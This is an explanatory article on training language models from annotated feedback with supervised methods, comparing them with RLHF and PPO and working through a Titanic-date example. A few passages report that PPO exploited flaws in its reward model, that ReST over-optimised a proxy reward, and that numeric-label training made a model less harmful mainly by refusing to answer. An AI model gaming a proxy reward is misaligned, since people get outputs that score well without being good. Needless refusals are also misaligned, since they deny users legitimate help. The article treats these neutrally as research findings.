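# Training language models on annotated feedback without reinforcement learning

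## Feedback, supervised learning and where reinforcement learning begins

A language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer people helpfully and correctly. For the further training they need feedback annotations, which are labels that people or other models attach to a response to indicate how good it is or what is wrong with it. A label can be a score, a written criticism, a highlighted word, a correction or a comparison with another response.

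The best-known way to use such labels is reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns by trial and error to produce responses that earn higher rewards. Other methods use the labels for supervised learning, which trains the model to reproduce or predict given text without maximising a reward.

### Token probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

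A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its n tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model might answer the prompt "When did the Titanic sink?" with "The Titanic sank in April 1913." The ship sank in April 1912, so only the last word is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the year is a single token and that after "April" the model gives "1912" a probability of 0.60 and "1913" a probability of 0.25. If a program samples tokens according to these probabilities, about one in four answers that begin this way will end in 1913, even though 1912 is the most likely choice. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability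 distribution over responses.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes these probabilities by showing the model target responses. Its usual objective is maximum likelihood: raise the log-probability of each token of the target. As a loss to minimise, averaged over a dataset of prompts and targets, that is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, except that developers mask out the prompt so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions.

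When the target for the last word is "1912", the loss on that token is −log 0.60, or about 0.51. A gradient step raises the target's raw score in proportion to 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 and lowers every other token's raw score in proportion to that token's probability, so "1913" goes down by 0.25 on the same scale. If the faulty response is the target instead, the step raises "1913" by 0.75. The formula is the same whether the target is good or bad, so a developer who has a bad response and a note explaining why it is bad has no obvious way to use the note. Most methods in this family are different ways of addressing that problem.

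One more quantity comes up constantly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The divergence KL(P ‖ Q) is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere. It averages over text drawn from P, so it is not symmetric. Lambert and Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, both derive that minimising the SFT loss minimises KL(data ‖ model), because the two differ only by the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. This divergence grows large wherever the model gives low probability to something the dataset contains. If some answers in the dataset say the ship sank in 1913, the best-fitting model will sometimes write 1913.

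### RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to maximise a number instead of to reproduce a target text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI developed much of the method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gave it the three-step form that became standard, and the resulting models were called InstructGPT.

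The first step is SFT on example responses, roughly 10,000 of them by Lambert's account. In the second, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model r, which gives any response a single number for its quality. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the reward model's loss is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that an annotator prefers the chosen response. InstructGPT's reward model drew on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts.

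In the third step the policy π writes responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of whatever scored well. PPO maximises the reward minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the penalty equals β times KL(π ‖ π_ref). Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and partly to keep the output coherent. Lambert shows that optimising the whole objective also amounts to minimising a KL divergence, but with the policy as the first argument, so the average is over text the model has just written rather than a fixed dataset.

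People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with this recipe to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers have since added stages, and the 2026 pipelines Lambert describes combine SFT, a great deal of reinforcement learning and, in many cases, a final round of distillation from specialist models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shortens the process by training the policy on the pairs of better and worse responses with a classification-style loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

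### What a single reward costs

The third step of RLHF usually uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value network, which PPO uses to estimate expected reward. The policy also has to generate text throughout this step, which ordinary SFT never requires. Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million responses from their policy during training. For summarisation, they kept collecting human labels during the run and retrained the reward model 19 times, since a model fitted to the original summaries could mislead once the policy's summaries had moved away from them. Lambert calls RLHF far more costly than simple instruction fine-tuning and warns of over-optimisation, where the policy keeps raising a reward that is only a proxy for what people want.

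The other complaint is that the feedback carries little information. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, and the choice among four that Ziegler and colleagues asked for carries at most two. Thousands of comparisons together can produce a useful reward model, but the reward still arrives only once per response. The Titanic answer gets one low number for all six words, and the algorithm needs many other samples to determine that the year was the problem.

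Ziegler and colleagues narrowed the feedback deliberately. In early experiments they found that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. But their summarisation models then learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source. One explanation they offer is that some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A labeller who clicks on the best of four summaries cannot also note that it is accurate but merely copied. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods for text generation, points out that neither scores nor rankings capture detailed information about what is wrong with an output.

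Past attempts to replace RLHF give some reason for caution about alternatives. Lambert recounts that after ChatGPT appeared, many papers offered limited instruction fine-tuning as an approximate substitute for RLHF, but as the literature matured, RLHF and related methods proved hard to do without. Lambert also points out that RLHF shows a model which responses to avoid, whereas SFT shows it only specific responses to learn. This is a weakness of training on good examples alone, but supervised learning may still be able to use bad examples if someone has marked what is bad about them.

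### Five annotations of one response

The table gives five kinds of annotation for the faulty answer about the Titanic.

| Kind | Annotation of "The Titanic sank in April 1913." | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 out of 5 | Where the fault lies, and what would be right |
| Critique | "The year is wrong. The ship sank in 1912." | Exactly which tokens to change |
| Marked span | "1913", marked as a factual error | The correct year |
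| Edit | Replace "1913" with "1912" | Why the change was necessary |
| Preferred alternative | "The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912." is better | Which difference mattered |

A critique is written feedback on one response, and a span is a stretch of words that an annotator has marked. In the last row, the preferred alternative corrects the year but also adds the day, so a learner cannot tell from this pair alone whether the annotator cared about accuracy or detail. The edit avoids this ambiguity because it changes only one word.

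Richer labels involve a trade-off, since simpler formats are often easier to collect and to use in training, according to *Bridging the Gap*. The edit, "The Titanic sank in April 1912," can serve directly as a new target for SFT. The critique contains as much information, but it cannot be used in the maximum-likelihood loss until a person or model turns it into a target, a weight or a piece of context. Real critiques are also often vaguer. "Check your dates" would be a fair comment on the same answer, but it doesn't give the correct year.

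### A working definition

A usable definition of where reinforcement learning begins has to go by what the training does, because the vocabulary of reinforcement learning also fits SFT. Sun describes text generation as a series of decisions, in which the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Under that description, plain SFT is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, which reinforcement learning researchers have studied for years. A method trains on annotated feedback without reinforcement learning if it computes its loss on annotated text and trains no policy to maximise a reward. The method may still use scores, for instance to decide which responses to keep. It may also put the feedback beside the response, rewrite the response, or lower the probability of particular words.

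Two practices fall between supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In repeated filtering, developers sample responses, keep those with good scores, fine-tune on them and sample again. Each round on its own is supervised learning, yet Lambert counts filtering by a reward model as the most basic RLHF technique. In self-distillation, a model learns to match the predictions it makes when its prompt includes extra information, such as a critique. This does not require a reward model, but the training text may be responses the model has just sampled, much as in reinforcement learning.

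### Origins in dialogue

The idea of learning from comments without a reward is older than RLHF for language models. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) asked whether a question-answering program could learn from whatever its conversation partner said next. Weston simulated ten kinds of supervision, including corrections, hints and simple right-or-wrong verdicts, for questions about films and short stories.

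The new method, forward prediction, trained the program to predict the teacher's reply. The network scored the candidate answers, received a marker showing which answer had been given, and predicted the reply from the two together. Predicting "No, that's incorrect" is hard without some idea of the correct answer, so practice at predicting replies also improved the answers. Afterwards Weston removed the layers that predicted replies and used the network's answers directly. When the teacher gave only words and no rewards, forward prediction reached 98% to 100% accuracy on the stories. Imitating rewarded answers reached 20% to 29%, since there were none to imitate. The setting somewhat favoured forward prediction, because the teacher spoke in templates and the wrong answers were evenly spread. When Weston skewed the wrong answers towards a single word, in a variant with simple right-or-wrong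 replies, accuracy fell from 93% to 68%.

*Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) used feedback from real people. The model learned from 1,000 labelled film questions and then received crowdworkers' written comments on 10,000 of its answers. Imitating the correct answers gave 37.5% accuracy, predicting the comments (forward prediction) gave 35.8%, and doing both gave 44.1%. Without any rewards for the 10,000 answers, the combination still reached 43.1%, so its accuracy depended mostly on the comments. In simulation, forward prediction's accuracy fell from 100% to 30% over repeated rounds of training, recovered, and then fell again. Once the model answered nearly everything correctly, it received too few negative replies and began predicting the same thing every time. Balancing the kinds of reply fixed this.

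Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, moved to open-ended chat. Their chatbot estimated its partner's satisfaction, and when the estimate was low, it asked what it should have said. It then trained on predicting the partner's reply alongside its main task of picking the right response from 20 candidates. With 20,000 ordinary training examples, adding 60,000 of these replies raised accuracy from 30.3% to 37.8%. With 131,000 ordinary examples, the gain was smaller, from 44.7% to 45.8%. The replies helped even though nearly half of them would have made no sense as lines of conversation ("tell me what your favorite breakfast food is").

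The same team tried the opposite approach, adding the chatbot's own responses as targets, and accuracy fell from 30.3% to 19.3%. When they added only the responses that the chatbot itself estimated to be satisfying, accuracy fell less, to 22.7%.

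## Keeping or weighting responses by their scores

Later methods also train a model on the better of its own responses, as Hancock and colleagues did without success, but they change the set-up. A separate scorer judges the responses, the model writes several for each prompt so that there is something to choose between, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. The usual name for this is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and one round has four steps:

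1. Sample K responses to each prompt in a batch from the current model.
2. Score every response with a reward model or, where answers are checkable, a program.
3. Keep the best response to each prompt, or every response above a threshold, and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept responses with the ordinary SFT loss.

The model in the Titanic example gives the right year 60% of the time, so four samples will include at least one right answer 97% of the time. If the model were right only 1% of the time, four samples would include a right answer only 4% of the time. A threshold would then usually leave nothing to train on, and a best-of-K rule would usually keep a wrong answer.

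### RAFT and ReST

In *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning), Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the recipe to LLaMA-7B, using conversations in which people had marked the better of two replies. They first fine-tuned the model on the better replies and trained a reward model that matched the human choices 75% of the time. Each round used 2,048 prompts. With K = 32, the average reward on held-out prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for PPO and 1.87 for the replies people had preferred. On 100 prompts, human judges favoured RAFT 66 times and PPO 14 times, with 20 ties. Against a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty, the margin was only 44 to 32. The comparison somewhat favours RAFT, because memory limits forced the team to train PPO through small add-on weights, while RAFT updated the whole model.

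Larger K raised the reward, but with diminishing returns. At a slightly lower sampling temperature, rewards were 2.18, 2.25 and 2.33 for K of 8, 16 and 32. RAFT needs only one network in memory at a time because sampling, scoring and training are separate stages. The kept responses can also come from another model. The reward of GPT-Neo-2.7B, a smaller model, rose from −1.23 to 0.21 when it trained on its own best responses and to 0.74 when it trained on LLaMA's.

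In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) reused each batch of samples for several rounds of training, because sampling takes the most compute. A "Grow" step samples responses and adds them to the original training data. Several "Improve" steps then filter the combined data with a rising threshold, for instance 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, and fine-tune the model on what passes. Each filtered set is better but smaller than the last, so the team lowered the learning rate to limit overfitting. RAFT is roughly ReST with one Improve step per Grow step.

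On a German-to-English translation benchmark, the average reward (now on a scale of 0 to 100) was 70.9 after plain supervised training. One Grow step with four Improve steps raised it to 77.8, and a second Grow step with three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1. PPO, with about as much data as a single Grow step, reached 71.6. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell by nearly 8 points, suggesting that PPO had exploited flaws in the reward model. ReST's BLEU score did not change.

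ReST still over-optimised its reward model, since replacing PPO with a supervised loss doesn't make the reward model any more reliable. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the supervised baseline, but their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's. They rated one Grow step highest, even though the reward kept rising with the second.

### From a cut-off to weights

A threshold treats a response that barely passes the same as an excellent one. The alternative is to train on all the responses and give the better ones more weight, and the RLHF objective itself implies a particular set of weights. That objective is to maximise

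E_π[ R(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average is over the policy's own responses. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns this into

−β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x)

with

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( R(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. It does not depend on π, so the best possible policy is π* itself: the reference model's distribution, tilted towards high scores. Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly, because it sums over every possible response. But a developer can sample from the reference model and fit a new model π_θ to π* by minimising KL(π* ‖ π_θ), which gives a weighted cross-entropy loss:

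L = −Σᵢ wᵢ log π_θ(yᵢ | x), with wᵢ = exp(Rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ/β)

The weights do not include the reference probability because the sampling already accounts for it. The two divergences have their arguments in opposite orders, so a model too small to match π* exactly may learn a different policy from the one it would learn with PPO.

Suppose the reference model generates three responses with scores of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, their raw weights are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which normalise to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

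| β | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At large β, this weighting is close to plain SFT on the model's own output, which teaches the model almost nothing. As β approaches zero, the weighting becomes RAFT's best-of-K rule. A small β therefore follows the scores closely but wastes data. At β = 0.25, the model in effect learns from one response in three, and if the scorer has overrated that response, the others have too little weight to do much to correct the mistake.

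An older version, reward-weighted regression, uses the reward itself as the weight. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) traces it to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and by Peters and Schaal in 2007. For the three responses above, it gives weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67. Unlike the exponential weights, these depend on where the scale starts. If a scorer adds 10 to every score, they become 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36. Stretching the scale does change the exponential weights, since doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β.

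Training on kept or weighted responses can alternate with sampling new ones. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes such a loop as expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure. One step weights the samples by how likely they are to earn a high reward, and the next fits the model to them. Neither step lowers a lower bound on the objective. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) had already stated the general view in their title, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*.

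### When filtering becomes a policy gradient

The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, samples responses from the current model and moves its parameters θ in the direction

E_{y∼π_θ}[ R(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong answers contribute nothing to the average. This leaves only the log-likelihood gradient on the right answers, which is what fine-tuning on a filtered batch computes.

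In the Titanic example, about 60 of the 100 samples end in "1912", and each of those raises that token's raw score by 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. Averaged over all 100 samples, the increase is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, the same as with REINFORCE. Averaging over only the 60 kept samples gives 0.40, a larger step in the same direction. Across many prompts, however, this gives more influence to the prompts the model usually fails.

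The match is exact only for the first gradient step, because after that the samples come from a slightly outdated model. Gulcehre and colleagues note that ReST's gradient resembles an online policy gradient only while the model is still close to the one that produced the data. REINFORCE can correct for this drift by multiplying each term by an importance ratio, the current model's probability for the text divided by the old model's. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) added this ratio to RAFT, limited how far it could move an update, and called the result RAFT++. Adding the ratio without the limits made RAFT worse. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 52.3% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks with RAFT, 56.1% with RAFT++ and 56.3% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt and reinforces those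 above the group's average.

Their REINFORCE baseline scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0, which lowers their probability. When the samples come from the current model, ∇ log π_θ averages to zero, so the expected gradient with scores of ±1 is twice the gradient with scores of 0 and 1. The penalty therefore affects the noise in the gradient estimate but not its average direction. It matters more when developers draw only a few samples per prompt and take several steps on each batch, as they normally do.

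A single round of training on a fixed set of scored responses is supervised learning, and filtering with one gradient step per fresh batch is REINFORCE. RAFT and ReST fall between the two, depending mostly on how often they resample. *ReST-RL* (2025) goes further by using rewards to select partial solutions and then running online reinforcement learning on new endings for them.

### Importance weights for old data

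Qin and Springenberg give a small example of what a single round of filtering loses. A player can pull a left lever, which pays out half the time, or a right lever, which always pays out. The data come from someone who pulled each lever equally often. Keeping only the successes removes all the evidence that the left lever often fails, and leaves twice as many right pulls as left pulls. A model trained on the remaining pulls therefore pulls left a third of the time. Its average reward is 5/6, and the best possible is 1.

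Fresh sampling would fix this gradually. If the new model plays and the developer filters again, the share of left pulls falls from 1/3 to 1/5, then to 1/9, and so on towards zero. Importance-weighted SFT gets the same effect from the old data. After the first round, the model pulls left with probability 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the original player, so each successful left pull gets a weight of 2/3 and each successful right pull gets 4/3. Training on the reweighted data brings the left share to 1/5.

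The theory behind this starts from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, applied to the ratio between the new model's probability for a response and the reference model's. It shows that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is tight while the ratio is 1 but loosens as the model moves away: at a ratio of 5, the right-hand side is only 2.6. Qin and Springenberg tighten it with an intermediate distribution q, a slightly older copy of the model in training, and minimise

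−Σ ( q(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) log π_θ(y | x)

over the kept responses. The ratio for a long response is a product over thousands of tokens and can become enormous or vanish, so they clip or smooth it.

They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions generated by a Gemini model. With importance weighting, the model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for plain SFT on the same data. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 64.1% compared with 60.6%. The AIME gain is uncertain because it amounts to three of the 30 problems, and Xiong and colleagues left the benchmark out of their own study because its results were too noisy. Most of the GPQA gain could also be achieved without importance weighting, since forcing the plain SFT model to produce longer reasoning raised its score to 63.6%.

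This experiment also departs from the theory. The weights require the probabilities of the model that wrote the data, and nobody outside Google can compute those for Gemini. Qin and Springenberg used their own starting model instead, so the ratio measures how far training has already raised each solution's probability, and the bound no longer strictly applies. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a rerun in which their method trained much like the paper's own alternative but ended with worse results.

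For data with graded scores, the pair also tried a cruder weighting that repeats good examples. In simulated robot control, they included a run once if it was in the top 10%, twice if it was in the top 5% and three times if it was in the top 2%. On a kitchen task, plain SFT scored 45.6, repetition 58.2, and repetition with importance weights 61.8, averaged over three training runs.

More recent work applies similar reasoning to SFT on text from any source, without scores. *GFT* (2026) treats SFT as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the target exactly and a weight of 1/π_θ(y | x). A target with a probability of 0.01 under the model gets a weight of 100, which helps explain why unfamiliar text can disrupt a model. Dynamic fine-tuning, from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), counteracts this weighting by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability.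 For "1912" the push becomes 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, the same as under the policy gradient. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that this helps on some reasoning tasks but is unstable on others, and adds a term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

### Training on the failures

Importance-weighted SFT still trains only on successes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT* (negative-aware fine-tuning), found a way to use wrong answers in a likelihood loss. Suppose the old model answers a question correctly at a rate r. Its distribution is then a mixture of its right answers, π⁺, and its wrong ones, π⁻:

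π_old = r π⁺ + (1 − r) π⁻

The old model's probabilities are known, and r can be estimated from the samples, so any guess at π⁺ determines π⁻. The team therefore trains one network to represent π⁺ and fits the implied π⁻ to the wrong answers. With ρ = π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x), the loss is −log ρ for a right answer and

−log( (1 − r ρ) / (1 − r) )

for a wrong one. In the Titanic example r is 0.60 and "1913" starts at 0.25, where the loss is zero. If training halves that probability, the loss falls to −0.56. If training raises it by half, the loss rises to 1.39, and at a probability of about 0.42 it becomes infinite. Chen and colleagues cap the weight of the penalty to prevent this, and they found that a tight cap worked better than a loose one that let very large penalties through.

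They compared the methods on six mathematics benchmarks. A program checked the answers, and each round used fresh samples. The table includes DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

| Method | Use of wrong answers | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Discards them | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| NFT | Fits the implied π⁻ | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| GRPO | Pushes them down | 49.5 | – |
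| DAPO | Pushes them down | 51.2 | 59.9 |

Training on wrong answers helps, and it helps the larger model more. But filtering alone provides 23 of the 30 points that the best 32-billion-parameter model gained. NFT is also hard to classify as an alternative to reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights on the prompts, its gradient equals GRPO's when the samples come from the current model. The two methods differ only in how they handle samples from earlier versions of the model.

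Training on failures helps partly by keeping a model's answers varied. Models that train only on their successes soon settle on a few ways of answering. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds, then slowed as its answers became more uniform, and GRPO overtook it. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcing only right answers improved the model's first attempt but reduced the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. Penalising only wrong answers improved both measures, and often matched PPO and GRPO.

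Xiong and colleagues also found cases where training on wrong answers does harm. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, REINFORCE did worse than plain RAFT (24.2% against 25.9%), and most of the damage came from prompts where every sampled answer was wrong. Removing those prompts accounted for most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE. The conflict with Zhu, Xia and colleagues' results is probably due to the starting models. Zhu, Xia and colleagues used Qwen models that were already fairly good at mathematics, so probability taken from a wrong answer had a fair chance of moving to a right one. The Llama model started at 13% accuracy, and when all its attempts at a problem fail, making them less likely doesn't show which answers should become more likely.

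When NFT penalises "The Titanic sank in April 1913", it lowers the probability of "The Titanic sank in April" as well as the wrong year. Only right answers that begin the same way cancel the unwanted part of the penalty. Xiong and colleagues suspect that wrong answers are of little use when labels are based on the final answer alone, because such labels are too coarse. An annotator's comment that "The year is wrong" would identify the error, but every method in this section would first reduce the comment to a number.

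## Training on responses together with their feedback

A comment such as "The year is wrong" can go into training whole if the model reads it. The developer puts the comment in front of the prompt, keeps the faulty answer as the target, and fine-tunes with the ordinary loss, now conditioned on the feedback c:

L = −log π_θ(y | x, c)

In the training text, the answer ending in "1913" follows the feedback "The year is wrong", and answers ending in "1912" follow "Correct". Training still raises the probability of "1913", but mainly when "The year is wrong" comes before it. When people use the model, the developer puts "Correct" in front of their questions. The developer doesn't have to set a threshold for which responses to keep, and even bad responses are useful because they help the model learn how responses with the two labels differ.

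The idea came from reinforcement learning research. The Decision Transformer (2021) learned to predict actions from the reward that followed them, and users then prompted it for actions that lead to a high reward.

### From score bands to phrases

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, conditioned a language model on bands of scores. They sampled continuations from GPT-2, scored them for toxicity with Google's Perspective API, sorted the pool by score and cut it into five equal bands. Each band had its own new token r_k, which went before the prompt. The loss was

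−log π_θ(y | x, r_k) + β Σₜ KL( π_ref(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_θ(· | x, r_k, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

where the second term keeps the model close to the original GPT-2. For the next round they sampled with the top band's token in front, added the new text to the pool and sorted everything again, so a continuation could drop a band as the pool improved. Asking for the top band mattered. When they sampled with a random band's token instead, the average toxicity of the worst continuation rose from 0.19 to 0.29.

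The original GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation out of 25 for 52% of 10,000 harmless-looking prompts. PPO reduced this to 4.4%. Quark reduced it to 3.5% and wrote slightly more fluent text than PPO, though human raters saw no difference in toxicity between the two on these prompts. Lu and colleagues call Quark a reinforcement learning algorithm because it repeatedly samples and scores new text. But its loss is maximum likelihood plus a penalty for drifting from the original model, so it falls between supervised learning and reinforcement learning, as RAFT and ReST do.

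A band token has no meaning to the model until training gives it one. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, used ordinary phrases instead. Each training text contained the question, then "Bad:" and the worse answer, then "Good:" and the better one, so the model had the worse answer in context while learning to write the better one. The loss covered only the answers. Because the two answers were often nearly identical, the model could predict the second well by copying the first, so the team hid up to 5% of the preceding tokens at random. At inference, the prompt ended in "Good:".

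In human comparisons of summaries by a 6-billion-parameter model, raters preferred Chain of Hindsight to RLHF 45% of the time and RLHF 31% of the time, with the rest ties. They also preferred it to a model conditioned on a label alone, without the second answer, by 42% to 30%, and to plain SFT by 44% to 28%. Since the margin over SFT was only slightly wider than the margin over the label-only model, the label contributed little by itself in this experiment, and most of the gain seems to have come from showing the two answers together.

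*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives each response seven ratings instead of a single verdict. The team, at NVIDIA, first used conversations rated by people to train a model that predicts a response's ratings. That model then labelled those conversations and a larger, unrated collection. A second model learned to write each response after a line listing its ratings, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". Finally, the team asked the second model for responses of quality 9 and rated the results with the first model. They then trained the second model again using the new ratings, so a response rated 5 became an example of quality 5.

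They measured each stage by having GPT-4 grade answers to 80 prompts, as a percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's total:

| Training of the 43-billion-parameter model | Score |
|---|---|
| All rated conversations, no labels | 79.7% |
| With human ratings as labels | 96.2% |
| With labels, focused on the 3,400 best responses | 98.1% |
| With predicted ratings as labels | 102.7% |
| With the additional, unrated collection | 103.7% |
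| With the final round on its own responses | 104.2% |

The labels account for most of the improvement. But focusing on the best responses did slightly better than using all of them, so the labels may have helped mainly by preventing the bad responses from doing harm. Predicted ratings worked better than human ones, probably because they smooth out differences between strict and lenient annotators. The comparison with ChatGPT is less reliable than the comparison between stages because SteerLM's answers were 60% longer and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Twelve human volunteers also ranked SteerLM first, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

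This training does not check whether a response has the ratings requested in the prompt. *HelpSteer2* (2024) introduced a second version that samples several responses for each request and trains the model towards the distribution that the rating model implies. The original format is still used as a baseline, for instance in *Steerable by Design* (2026), which is about adding such conditions during pretraining.

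Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, tested whether the wording of the labels matters. Their method, ALT, follows Quark's loop but replaces the five tokens with "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". With ALT, 0.4% of prompts had at least one toxic continuation, compared with 1.8% with Quark. For summaries, the labels ran from "Horrible" to "Excellent". GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's half the time, compared with 36% for Quark's, although PPO had trained on 116,000 prompts and the other two on 19,000. A pretrained model has already learned something about what "Excellent" means, but it has to learn the meaning of Quark's tokens from the training data.

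In a test on dialogue, the team also compared phrases with SteerLM-style numbers derived from the same judgements. Training with phrases made the model both less harmful and more helpful, whereas training with numbers made it less harmful largely by making it less helpful, for example by refusing to answer. The paper's headline figure, 62% less toxicity than PPO, is weaker evidence because PPO's score comes from an older version of the Perspective API. Switching to the newer version alone lowered the score of an unchanged Quark model from 0.196 to 0.148.

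ALT did not improve the model when the feedback was free text. GPT-3.5 wrote its own comments on each summary rather than choosing from a fixed list of phrases, and after six rounds GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the starting model's only 51% of the time. Abadal Lloret and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary, and they suspect this inconsistency was the cause.

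### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, returned to free text and worked out what a model conditioned on feedback should learn. Suppose a reference model writes responses and a reviewer then comments on them, with p(c | x, y) the probability that response y draws comment c. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of responses that lie behind a given comment:

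P(y | x, c) = π_ref(y | x) p(c | x, y) / Σ π_ref(y′ | x) p(c | x, y′)

The sum runs over all possible responses y′ and does not depend on y, so the result is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · p(c | x, y). Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.2, and a reviewer praises right answers with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.1. The probability of a right answer with praise is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and that of a wrong answer with praise is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. A model that learns this distribution exactly is right with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69 when conditioned on praise, and about 0.03 when conditioned on blame.

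This is the tilted distribution π* from the RLHF objective, with β = 1 and log p(c⁺ | x, y) as the reward, where c⁺ is praise. A developer could in principle reach it with PPO, but the reward is unavailable because nobody can calculate the probability that a human reviewer would write a particular sentence. The formula also can't guide generation token by token, because the reviewer comments only on finished responses.

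Luo and colleagues avoid both problems by reversing the KL divergence and averaging it over the feedback that actually occurs:

E_c[ KL( P(· | x, c) ‖ π_θ(· | x, c) ) ] = −E_{y,c}[ log π_θ(y | x, c) ] + constant

On the right-hand side, the reference model generates the response y and the reviewer writes the comment c. The equality holds because sampling a comment and then a response given that comment yields the same distribution of pairs as sampling a response and then a comment on it. Estimating the right-hand side requires only samples, and minimising it is ordinary SFT with the comment placed before the prompt. The result is a feedback-conditional policy.

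If the reviewer always judges correctness accurately, asking for praise gives the reference model's distribution restricted to correct answers. Rejection sampling targets the same distribution, so one round of training on feedback has no theoretical advantage over one round of rejection sampling when only correctness matters. Training on feedback may have an advantage when the feedback is mixed. A model might see one program that reviewers call correct but slow and another they call fast but wrong, and learn from the two how to write one that is correct and fast. Luo and colleagues compare this to image generators, which can draw a banana surfing after training on separate pictures of bananas and surfers. Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this, because it determines the model's behaviour only for comments that actually occur. If no response to a prompt ever earned full praise, the result of asking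 for it depends on how well the model generalises.

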